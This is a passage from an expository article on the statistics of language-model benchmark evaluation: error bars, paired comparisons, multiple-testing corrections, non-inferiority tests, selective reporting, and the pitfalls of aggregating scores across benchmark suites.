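The targeted model improved on two mathematics benchmarks but lost 1.06 points on GSM8K. Of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, it answered 14 fewer correctly than before and 17 fewer than the control. Li and colleagues offer two harmless explanations but say they can't decide between them. The drop may be noise, or the model may have learned to reach more correct solutions without yet producing them on its first attempt.

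They also argue that the model had not become worse in general, because there was no comparable drop on eleven benchmarks of language, knowledge and reading. Eight of the scores rose, and the average across all eleven rose by 0.6 points. RACE fell by 0.96 points, nearly as much as GSM8K, but it fell further in the control run, so the targeting probably didn't cause the drop. Compared with the control, the largest loss was 0.72 points and the average change was close to zero.

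This is good evidence against a broad decline, but much weaker evidence against a slight decline in grade-school arithmetic, because none of the eleven benchmarks focuses on that. The eleven also leave out the coding benchmarks, including MBPP, on which the targeted model lost 2 points.

#### What 128 attempts can show

For their second explanation, Li and colleagues rely on tests in which the model makes 128 attempts at each question and gets credit if any of them is correct. This score is called pass@128. If a model has probability p of solving a question on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

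pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will nearly always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Repeated attempts are therefore a useful check on an apparent loss, because they help to distinguish a model that can no longer find an answer from one that can find it but usually gives another. This is close to the distinction between capability and behaviour.

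The targeted model's pass@128 on the 2025 AIME was 26.7%, or eight of 30 problems, while the control solved two. On MATH-500, the targeted model scored 81.0% and the control 77.2%. But Li and colleagues did not measure pass@128 on GSM8K, the benchmark whose drop they wanted to explain.

Some of the targeted model's gain on AIME may come from giving usable answers more often. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 128 times per problem would find the right answer to about 12% of them. The control scored 6.7%, which suggests that many of its replies contained no usable answer.

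Running pass@128 on GSM8K would not have helped much either. A model that gets 69% of the questions right on the first attempt would probably solve nearly all of them at least once in 128 attempts, so both models would score close to 100%. The average share of correct attempts would be more useful, because it would show whether the targeted model had become less reliable and would depend much less on luck than a single attempt. If a model's chance of solving a question falls from 90% to 70%, its pass@128 is still practically 100%, but a user who asks once is three times as likely to get a wrong answer.

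Noise is a reasonable explanation for a change of 14 questions after a single training run, and the gains on MathQA and MATH make a general loss of mathematical ability unlikely. Both points support Li and colleagues' view that the drop is harmless. Their second explanation is not well supported. It assumes that GSM8K has an unusually large share of problems in which the model must keep track of several conditions at once. On such problems, the targeted model did slightly worse than the control with one attempt and better with 128. Li and colleagues had already labelled the GSM8K questions by the steps they require, so they could have counted these problems, but they say they did not check. Without that check, one could use the same argument to dismiss almost any small drop on a test that allows one attempt.

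## Telling a real change from chance across many benchmarks

Li and colleagues could not tell whether their model's 14-question drop on GSM8K was noise. Statistical analysis can often answer such a question, or at least show how much more testing is needed to answer it.

### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar ones. The score then estimates how well the model would do on the whole supply, which is what NIST calls generalized accuracy. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. If a model gets a share p of n questions right,

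SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a score of 70% on 500 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 66% to 74%. If two models each score about 70% on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.9 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

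Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so small benchmarks are imprecise. If a model solves half of the 30 problems in one year's AIME, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, has eight tasks. The best model scored 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model is probably better than the experts on tasks like these, but its true score could be anywhere from slightly above the baseline to about four times as high.

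The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. MGSM contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, so a model that can't do one of them will probably fail it in all ten. To allow for this, Miller takes each pair of questions in the same group, multiplies their differences from the average score, and adds these products to the variance. The products are mostly positive if the model tends to get the questions in a group all right or all wrong, and roughly cancel out if it doesn't. For Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP. DROP's 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and they gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would have.

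### Comparing the same questions

A developer who tests a base model and its further-trained version on the same questions can do much better than 2.9 points, because a lucky choice of questions helps both models. Suppose 35 of the 500 answers go from wrong to right after training, 25 go from right to wrong, and the other 440 don't change. With b gains and c losses,

change = (b − c)/n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

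The change is 10/500, or 2 points, and its standard error is √59.8/500, or about 1.5 points. Testing the models on separate questions would take more than three times as many questions to get the same precision. The 95% interval runs from −1 to +5 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

The two scores alone don't determine this error. If 12 answers had become right and 2 wrong, the change would also have been 2 points, but the error would have been only 0.7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Readers can calculate the error if the developer publishes the number of answers that changed in each direction.

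The loss of 14 questions on GSM8K is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than about 51 answers changed in total. (At that level, an unchanged model will appear to have changed one time in 20.) Another 100 billion tokens of training very probably changed more answers than that, so the best guess is that the loss is noise. Counting the changed answers would show whether this guess is right.

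Miller gives an invented example in which this kind of analysis reverses a first impression. A model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three benchmarks, by slightly wider margins than Galleon's on the third.

| Benchmark (invented scores) | Galleon minus Dreadnought | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
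| MGSM | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's lead on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, is statistically significant. Miller says a careful analyst would therefore lean towards Galleon, even though Dreadnought first appeared better overall. That goes a little too far, because although Galleon is very probably better at MATH, it could still be 7 points worse at HumanEval, which has only 164 questions. Anyone choosing a model to write code would benefit from more coding results before deciding.

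### Questions, answers and training runs

The choice of questions is only one source of error. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If the model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the results, Miller divides the variance of the score like this:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

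In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of getting a question right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

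Taking several answers per question can help a lot on a small benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Under assumptions like those above, and with moderate agreement between two models about which questions are hard, a developer who takes one answer per question has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points (statisticians call this probability the power of the test). With ten answers per question, that difference falls to about 7.5 points. A base model and its further-trained version usually agree more than two unrelated models do, so a developer comparing them could probably detect somewhat smaller differences.

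Some evaluators set the temperature, which controls how freely a model picks less likely tokens, to zero to remove the randomness in its answers, but Miller advises against this. At zero temperature, a model always gives its likelier answer to a true-or-false question, so every question becomes a certain success or a certain failure. If the model's chances of success at the normal temperature are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this change triples the variance between questions to 1/4, which equals the total variance for a single answer at the normal temperature. The evaluator gains no precision and can no longer reduce the variance by averaging repeated attempts. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability it gives to the correct option, which removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

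Training adds a third source of error, which these formulas leave out. Repeating a training run with a different random seed, the number that sets the order of the examples and other chance events, produces a slightly different model. This variation matters a lot when someone claims that a training method improves models, but not when they are deciding whether to release one particular checkpoint, because users will get only that checkpoint. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the paired comparison also has an error of 1.5 points, the combined error is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points. Adding questions can never bring that below 1.5, but averaging four training runs would cut the training part to 0.75.

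Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for less demanding ways to measure this kind of noise. One is to track how scores go up and down between the checkpoints of a single run, which happens even late in training, when the model is improving slowly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares the size of these movements with a benchmark's signal, or how well it separates better models from worse ones. It covers 30 benchmarks and 375 open models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Benchmarks with more signal relative to their noise were more reliable for making decisions based on small experiments, and averaging results over several checkpoints consistently helped. However, all the checkpoints of one run share its seed, so averaging them can't show how a second run would have turned out.

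*Signal and Noise* also finds that dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark makes the overall result more reliable. This is risky for someone looking for side effects, because a noisy part may be the only one that tests some skill.

These calculations don't account for faults that affect every run in the same way, such as a wrong answer key or leaked questions. More runs would only measure the wrong score more precisely. Statistical significance also doesn't identify the cause of a change. Li and colleagues investigated a 22-point fall on BBH that was far too large to be chance, but the model's reasoning had not declined.

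### The price of testing many benchmarks

Each extra benchmark adds another chance of a false alarm. When a model hasn't changed, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing a change. Across ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and across 20 it is 64%. These chances are somewhat lower for related benchmarks, because their false alarms tend to occur together.

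The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. The statistician Sture Holm published a simple way to do this in 1979. It starts from the p-value of each test, which is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if the model hadn't really changed. The analyst puts the m p-values in order, smallest first, and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. Here are invented results for ten benchmarks:

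| Benchmark (invented) | p-value | Holm's limit | Real change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.001 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| Code | 0.004 | 0.0056 | Yes |
| Instruction following | 0.006 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Reading | 0.030 | 0.0071 | Not shown |
| Knowledge | 0.040 | 0.0083 | Not shown |
| Five others | above 0.05 | | Not shown |

The developer reports three changes with Holm's correction and would have reported five without any correction. With the older Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with the first limit of 0.005, the developer would have missed the change in instruction following.

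Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even if the benchmarks are related. Suppose k of the ten skills haven't changed. When the analyst reaches the first of these in the list, at least k p-values remain, so its limit is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k unchanged skills gets a p-value that low is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

But the correction makes it easier to miss real changes. If a single test at the 5% level would detect a certain change 80% of the time, a test at the 0.5% level, which is Holm's first limit for ten benchmarks, would detect it only about half the time. That may be acceptable for a researcher who wants to announce that a method works, but it is a poor tradeoff for a developer looking for harm before a release, because a false alarm leads to a little more testing, while a missed decline reaches users.

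Such a developer could run the whole suite without a correction, then test again wherever a drop appears, preferably on new questions. The second test covers only one benchmark, so it needs no correction for the other nine. Repeating the old questions would take less work, but it would check only for chance variation in the model's answers.

### One test across several benchmarks

A researcher can test whether one system is better than another across all the benchmarks together, instead of testing each benchmark separately. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two systems. The researcher calculates the change on each benchmark, ranks the changes by size while ignoring their direction, and then adds up the ranks of the gains and of the losses separately. If neither system is consistently better,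 the two totals should be about equal. Using ranks keeps one very large change from deciding the result, which happened with a single planning benchmark in the Transferability Index.

In the controlled study by Huan and colleagues, SFT with long reasoning raised the model's score on five of twelve benchmarks and lowered it on seven. When the changes are ranked by size, the ranks of the gains add up to 42 and those of the losses to 36, which gives a p-value of about 0.85 in a signed-rank test. The test therefore shows no sign of a consistent difference between the trained model and its base, despite the large changes on AIME and IFEval. It is designed to detect a general improvement or decline, so it rarely detects the effect of training that makes a model much better at some things and much worse at others.

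The RL model in the same study improved on all twelve benchmarks. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all twelve would move in the same direction about once in 2,000 times. This overstates the evidence a little because two of the benchmarks are different years of the same competition, so their scores are not fully independent.

Dror and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, ask instead on how many datasets one system is really better. Counting the p-values below 0.05 gives too high an answer, because running many tests produces false alarms. They test the claim that the system is better on at least one dataset, then on at least two, and so on, and report the highest number that the evidence supports. If the datasets may be related, this equals the number of results that remain significant after Holm's correction.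 If they are independent, a more powerful version that pools the weaker results can support a higher number, though it doesn't show which datasets they are. For a further-trained model, the researcher would count gains and losses separately. A summary such as "better on at least four benchmarks and worse on at least three" would describe the SFT model much better than one overall p-value does.

### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

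Suppose a change lowers a model's true score by 3 points, as the instruction to write shorter answers may have done in Claude Code. If the developer tests the affected skill on 500 questions, with a paired standard error of again about 1.5 points, a test at the 5% level will miss the drop about half the time. A smaller or noisier benchmark would miss it more often, so a developer who treats "not significant" as a pass has an incentive to use one.

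A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the developer fixes a margin, which is the largest loss that would be acceptable. The new model passes only if the largest plausible loss is smaller than the margin. With a one-sided 95% limit, the condition is

observed loss + 1.645 × SE < margin.

With a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 1.5, a model whose score doesn't change has a largest plausible loss of 2.5 points, so it passes. If the score falls by 1 point, the largest plausible loss is 3.5 points and the model fails, even though the fall is far from significant by an ordinary test. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the result, because otherwise they could pick one just large enough to pass. In Miller's example, Galleon's largest plausible loss on HumanEval is about 6.6 points by this rule, so Galleon would fail with any margin a buyer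 of coding models would be likely to accept.

If 12% of answers change, as in the earlier example, a model that is truly no worse than its base will also often fail, passing a 500-question test only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 820 questions. Even then, if ten benchmarks are independent, a harmless change has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% would require a 97.8% chance of passing each test, which takes nearly 1,800 questions per benchmark. The chance of passing all ten is higher than 11% when results on different benchmarks move together, but this should be checked before relying on it.

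The developer doesn't need Holm's correction here. If a model is worse by the full margin on even one benchmark, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that benchmark, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

A developer can calculate how many questions a benchmark needs before running it. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, in an example with moderate agreement between the models and no randomness in the answers. With one random answer per question, under the assumptions used for GPQA Diamond, it would need about four times as many. Few suites could include enough questions on every skill, so most will miss small losses on some of them. Publishing the smallest loss that each benchmark could reliably detect would show readers which losses it might miss.

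### TASTE, with 92 pairs

All of these problems occur in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with colleagues about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left them with 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

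A model that guesses will average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, so 95% of its scores will fall between about 40% and 60%. The models in the study scored from about 41% to 60%. Only the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored above the range expected from guessing, and only barely.

Even that result is weak evidence, because Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, at least one would have scored above the range expected from guessing 38% of the time. Under Holm's correction, the best model would need about 66% to be distinguishable from chance. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. But each rise is about 11 pairs, and both come from the same 92 pairs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

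The pairs also aren't independent. A model that badly misjudges one proposal could get all ten of its pairs wrong and lose 11 points, which is twice the standard error. Miller's adjustment for groups would need extending, because each pair belongs to two groups, one for each proposal. If reusing proposals raises the error by half, guessing would produce scores from 35% to 65%, and Fable 5's score would be well inside that range. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders of the proposals and two versions of the prompt, which reduces the effect of randomness in the answers but doesn't add any proposals.

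The evidence that models did worse than experienced researchers is stronger than the evidence that any model beat guessing. The researchers' 77% comes from 85 pairs and has an error of about 4.6 points, so the 17-point difference between them and Fable 5 has an error of roughly 7. Choosing the best of 19 models also makes the gap look smaller than it would for a typical model. Reused proposals weaken both comparisons, but the evidence for the gap between models and researchers is still stronger.

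Some of the paper's explanations are based on very little data. Baig and colleagues report that models improved by 17 points without the question that had prompted the proposals, which suggests that the models had given too much weight to how well a proposal answered it. This result comes from 18 pairs, so 17 points is about three pairs for a single model. The explanation is still plausible, because the models' written justifications often relied on the question.

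If a newer model scored 45% on TASTE, the score could easily be due to chance, so it would be weak evidence that models were getting worse at judging research or that recent training had damaged this skill. Half of all guessing models score below 50%. A score below chance is notable only if it is under about 40%, or even lower after accounting for the reuse of proposals. A model that scored that low would be responding to something related to the researchers' preferences, but in the wrong direction, for example by favouring proposals for a quality that the researchers disliked.

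A comparison with an older model would be even weaker evidence. With 92 independent pairs, a developer could reliably tell two models apart only if their accuracies differed by about 15 to 20 points, depending on how often the models agreed with each other. A fall from 60% to 50% between two versions could easily be due to chance. The benchmark would need about 190 independent pairs, roughly twice as many as it has, even to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one model with a true accuracy of 60% from random guessing.

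## Which benchmarks to report and how to combine them

Developers decide which benchmarks to run and which scores to publish. For any one skill, they usually publish only a few. Shibaev and colleagues point out that the GPT-5 model card reports two coding benchmarks. The Qwen3 technical report gives four, three of which consist of self-contained problems. Papers on post-training often report just one, because space and computing power are limited and each extra benchmark needs its own testing software. Researchers also tend to choose a benchmark close to what they were trying to improve, which is the kind least likely to reveal a side effect.

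### What developers leave out

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 configurations of their models. The scores came from 148 benchmarks, but the average configuration had a score on only 15, so a table of all the configurations and benchmarks would be about 10% full. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, has filled 64% of a table of 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks.

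Some abilities hardly appear in developers' reports. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 23 model releases and found that eight reported no multilingual results and twenty gave no analysis of contamination. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that when developers tested recent commercial releases for social bias, they used BBQ, either alone or with one other benchmark.

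Developers may omit a score because the benchmark no longer separates the best models, but they may also do so to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison. Readers usually can't tell which reason applies. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500. The best models already get over 90% on MMLU. Newer benchmarks can saturate just as quickly. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores between 88.2% and 90.6% for models from five developers.

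Developers who drop an easy benchmark may also overlook that it can still show when a model gets worse. A model that scores 95% on MATH-500 has little room to improve, but its developer would want to know if the score fell to 85% after training on something else.

*GardenBench* (2026) says that providers publish the benchmarks on which they do well and leave out the rest. The audits above don't prove this, because an empty cell may mean that nobody ran the test. But selection alone could produce an apparent gain. Suppose training has not changed a model, and its developer compares it with its base on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the developer publishes only the five best results, they will show an average gain of about 1.8 points.

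### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can decide which model ranks first, even when nobody is trying to mislead. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared 55 models' average scores on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. Across these 70 sets, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways. Many of the models were variations on the same basic design, so they may have been close in ability, which makes changes in ranking more likely. Further-trained versions of one base model are often just as close in ability.

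In a recent example, Shibaev and colleagues tested four checkpoints built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on five coding tasks, and none leads on more than two. Skywork-SWE has the highest average on eight of the ten possible sets of three tasks, and R2EGym-32B-Agent has the highest on the other two. SWE-agent-LM-32B leads on SWE-bench but never has the highest average over three or more tasks. Some of these gaps are within the margin of error, so the example shows how easily the winner changes rather than which checkpoint is best.

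Dehghani and colleagues also describe fields with no agreed set of tasks, where researchers can pick the ones that suit their method. They call this "rigging the lottery" and say it can happen inadvertently. Post-training research is open to the same problem, since researchers choose their own benchmarks.

Using more benchmarks makes the result depend less on which ones happen to be chosen, up to a point. Lin and Lin ranked models using either a suite of ten well-known benchmarks or their full pool, then checked each ranking against held-out benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.80 with the ten to 0.84 with the full pool (the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.02 to 0.05). So the ten benchmarks predicted how models would rank on other benchmarks almost as well as the full pool did. However, this comparison covers models from many developers and provides little evidence about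 finding the side effects of one training run.

### Five ways to combine scores

A suite produces a table, and most readers want one number. In this invented example, a developer trains three versions of one base model.

| Invented scores | Base | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 10 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Code | 50 | 74 | 54 | 50 |
| Reading | 80 | 79 | 84 | 78 |
| Instruction following | 85 | 84 | 88 | 83 |
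| Mean score | 56.3 | **61.8** | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| Mean relative gain | | 11% | 14% | **29%** |
| Average rank | | 2.0 | **1.5** | 2.5 |
| Win rate | | 50% | **75%** | 25% |
| Gain on a fitted scale | | 0.23 | **0.27** | 0.17 |

A ranks first by the plain mean because of its 24-point gain in code. A point counts the same on every benchmark, so benchmarks with large differences between models influence the mean most.

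C has the highest mean relative gain, which divides each change by the base model's score. Its rise from 10 to 22 counts as a 120% gain, which outweighs its failure to improve on any other benchmark. The Transferability Index has the same fault.

Ranking the three models on each benchmark and averaging the ranks picks B, which comes first twice and second twice. The win rate is the share of one-on-one comparisons that a model wins across all benchmarks. With m models and no ties,

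win rate = (m − average rank)/(m − 1),

so the two methods always give the same order. Both ignore the size of a difference. A's 20-point lead over B in code counts for no more than B's 4-point lead over A in instruction following.

A fitted scale, like the one behind Epoch's index, is meant to account for differences in difficulty. The last row uses a simple version, the average change in ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives every benchmark the same slope. Moving from 80% to 84% then counts for more than moving from 50% to 54%. B comes out narrowly ahead of A, but its lead could grow if the slope for code were steeper, or disappear if it were shallow enough for A to win. A real fit estimates the slopes from many models' scores, and those estimates have errors too.

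Each method measures something slightly different, and a developer who chooses one after seeing the scores can choose the winner. None of the five summaries shows that A and C got slightly worse at reading and following instructions.

Including similar benchmarks can also distort the mean. If the developer added a second, similar coding benchmark, A's lead would grow, even though the new scores would add little information about the models. Lin and Lin tested this effect by adding complete copies of benchmarks to their pool. With equal weights on a fitted scale, models moved by 1.95 places on average. When benchmarks with similar descriptions got less weight, the average fell to 0.63. The two weightings predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks about equally well, so the main benefit of the second is protection against duplicates.

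### Diversity and stability

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn people's rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmark suites by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The first condition is that the rule must work for any combination of rankings. It must also put one model above another if that model ranks higher on every task, and it must not always copy the ranking from one particular task. The order of two models must depend only on how they rank against each other on each task, regardless of which other models are in the table.

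Win rates break the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models compete on nine tasks:

- on four tasks, the order is 1, 2, 3;
- on three tasks, it is 2, 3, 1;
- on two tasks, it is 3, 1, 2.

Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Now a fourth model enters. It loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three of them. Model 2 therefore gains nine wins and model 1 gains six, so model 2 leads by 19 to 16, although neither has changed. (The paper gives model 1 a total of 17, but its rankings produce 16.)

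The theorem doesn't apply to mean scores, because they use the size of each difference, but they have a similar weakness. Zhang and Hardt considered replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels. This moves all models' scores towards the level of guessing without changing their expected order on that task. If half the labels are random, the gaps between models shrink by half, and so does the task's influence on the mean. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mixture of noise that would change the overall ranking most. They also measured each suite's diversity, which is how much the order of models differs between its tasks, on a scale from 0 (the same order on every task) to 1.

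| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that switch order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

A random shuffle would reverse about 50% of pairs. The correlation between diversity and this kind of instability was 0.96. For suites that use win rates, the researchers added weaker models to see how far this could reorder the top fifth. In more than half of the eleven suites, at least one leading model moved by half the length of the ranking or more.

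These are worst cases, and the Open LLM Leaderboard figure is probably exaggerated because Zhang and Hardt used only its top 100 models. Among models with nearly the same average, one that scores lower on some tasks must score higher on others, so the tasks will seem to disagree more than they would across all models.

The noise is also arguably a relevant change. Adding it affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight, and if the tasks measure different skills, changing the weights should change the ranking. On this reading, the result is that any ranking from a diverse suite depends on someone's view about which skills matter. A single number leaves out more as the suite becomes more varied, so readers gain more from seeing the separate scores.

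Arrow's theorem requires at least three candidates, so it doesn't apply when a developer compares a model only with its base. The developer must still choose how to weight the benchmarks. In the invented table, C beats the base model on the plain mean, but it would lose if mathematics had a tenth of the weight given to each of the other benchmarks.

Contradictions also appear when people combine accuracy with speed or other measures. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares three models on MMLU's formal logic questions by accuracy, response time and answer length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. The paper found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

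The same paper looks for conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be ordered so that performance on each measure peaks at a single model and declines steadily on either side. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. The condition held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. An analyst can check it before publishing a ranking, though a consistent ranking may still hide a loss on one measure.

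### When adding up scores is valid

Adding scores makes the most sense if all the questions measure the same ability and have nothing else in common. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared six possible structures and adopted one with a general factor behind every question and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. These factors resemble the general and specific parts of the invented model of scores described earlier.

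On answers not used to fit the structures, the adopted structure gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a single general factor. The general factor therefore accounts for much of the predictive accuracy, but the benchmarks also measure something it doesn't capture. Under every structure, some questions remained related in ways that neither kind of factor explained, so treating them as independent makes total scores look too precise.

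When scores have this structure, an average can measure general capability very well. Suppose that, among models of similar age, the general part and each specific part have a standard deviation of 5 points. On one benchmark, general capability accounts for 25/(25 + 25), or half, of the variance in scores. In the average of ten benchmarks, the specific parts mostly cancel out, and the share rises to 25/(25 + 2.5), or 91%.

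But the same cancellation hides side effects. If training lowers the part of a score specific to one benchmark by 10 points, the average of ten benchmarks falls by only 1. The average is useful for comparing models overall but poor at showing damage to one skill. Such uneven effects are common enough to matter. Hardy and colleagues found that post-training practices can push scores on some benchmarks in opposite directions, even after allowing for model size and who submitted the model. Many entries on the leaderboard are further-trained or merged versions of a few base models, so the finding is especially relevant to post-training, though it does not isolate the effect of any one training method.

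### Objections to large suites

#### Cost and redundancy

Running many benchmarks often takes little computing power compared with training. For a harmless change to have a good chance of passing every non-inferiority test, a suite of ten benchmarks needs about 1,800 questions in each, or 36,000 answers from the two models. That is about 5% of the answers generated in one pass of the RL run by Huan and colleagues, where the model wrote 16 answers to each of about 47,000 problems, or roughly 750,000 in total. Agent benchmarks take much more computing power per task, so a small laboratory might run them only on the final checkpoint.

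Many benchmark questions may be redundant. *metabench* used data from more than 5,000 language models to find the most informative questions in six popular benchmarks. The answers to fewer than 3% of the 28,632 questions were enough to estimate a model's score on each full benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and its total score with a typical error of 0.58 points.

This is a strong argument against running every question to find out roughly where a model ranks, but a much weaker one when developers are checking for side effects. An error of 1.24 points is about as large as many of the changes they want to detect, although some of the error may cancel out when they compare a model with its base. More importantly, the method predicts the missing answers from patterns across thousands of models, and a new training run can break those patterns.

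Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions includes 30 about reading tables, and models' scores on these nearly always follow their overall scores. A program that selects a smaller set of questions to predict the average could drop all 30 and still predict it well. If training then lowers a model's accuracy on tables from 80% to 20%, the model gets 18 more questions wrong and its score on the full benchmark falls by 1.8 points, but its score on the shortened one may not change. A developer can use a short benchmark for frequent checks during training, but should run the full one before release and look at the scores on its parts separately.

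In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reduced the results to eight skills, including long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost equal ratings for user preference, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different skill profiles. The number of skills depends partly on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors, but the results suggest that a developer can cut many overlapping tasks while keeping at least one or two for each skill.

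#### Leaked questions

A larger suite of benchmarks offers little protection if the model has seen all of them, because the model's scores would all be too high and would agree with one another.

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, proposes training every model on the same examples of a task before comparing them, so that they are equally prepared. This could make comparisons between rival base models much fairer. It is less suitable for finding regressions, because the extra training could restore a skill that the released model no longer shows to its users. To find regressions, a developer needs some questions that were written after the model's training data ends or kept private.

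#### Training for the whole suite

If buyers start to look at a suite, developers will train for it. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. On the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the median across 4,507 models is 13 tasks when the leaderboard uses the mean and 22 when it uses win rates. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, the medians are 16 with the mean and 44.5 with win rates.

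So a suite is harder to game than a single benchmark, particularly with win rates, even though adding a weak model to the comparison can reorder the others under that method. The calculation assumes that training on a task puts the model first on it and leaves its other scores unchanged. Real training changes other scores too, which could make gaming harder or easier. A model already near the top needs to train on fewer tasks to game the suite than the median model does.

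Lambert (2026) says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, whereas creating meaningful benchmarks for the leading models is hard. A developer with enough money could therefore probably improve on every task in a public suite. If the tasks are varied enough, much of that work will be useful to customers, but it may not improve performance on tasks outside the suite. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recommends publishing results on held-out tasks alongside results on the benchmarks that developers target.

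#### Are benchmarks only good for rankings?

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as Quanta Magazine reports, and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He thinks they are good at ranking models. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies don't carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

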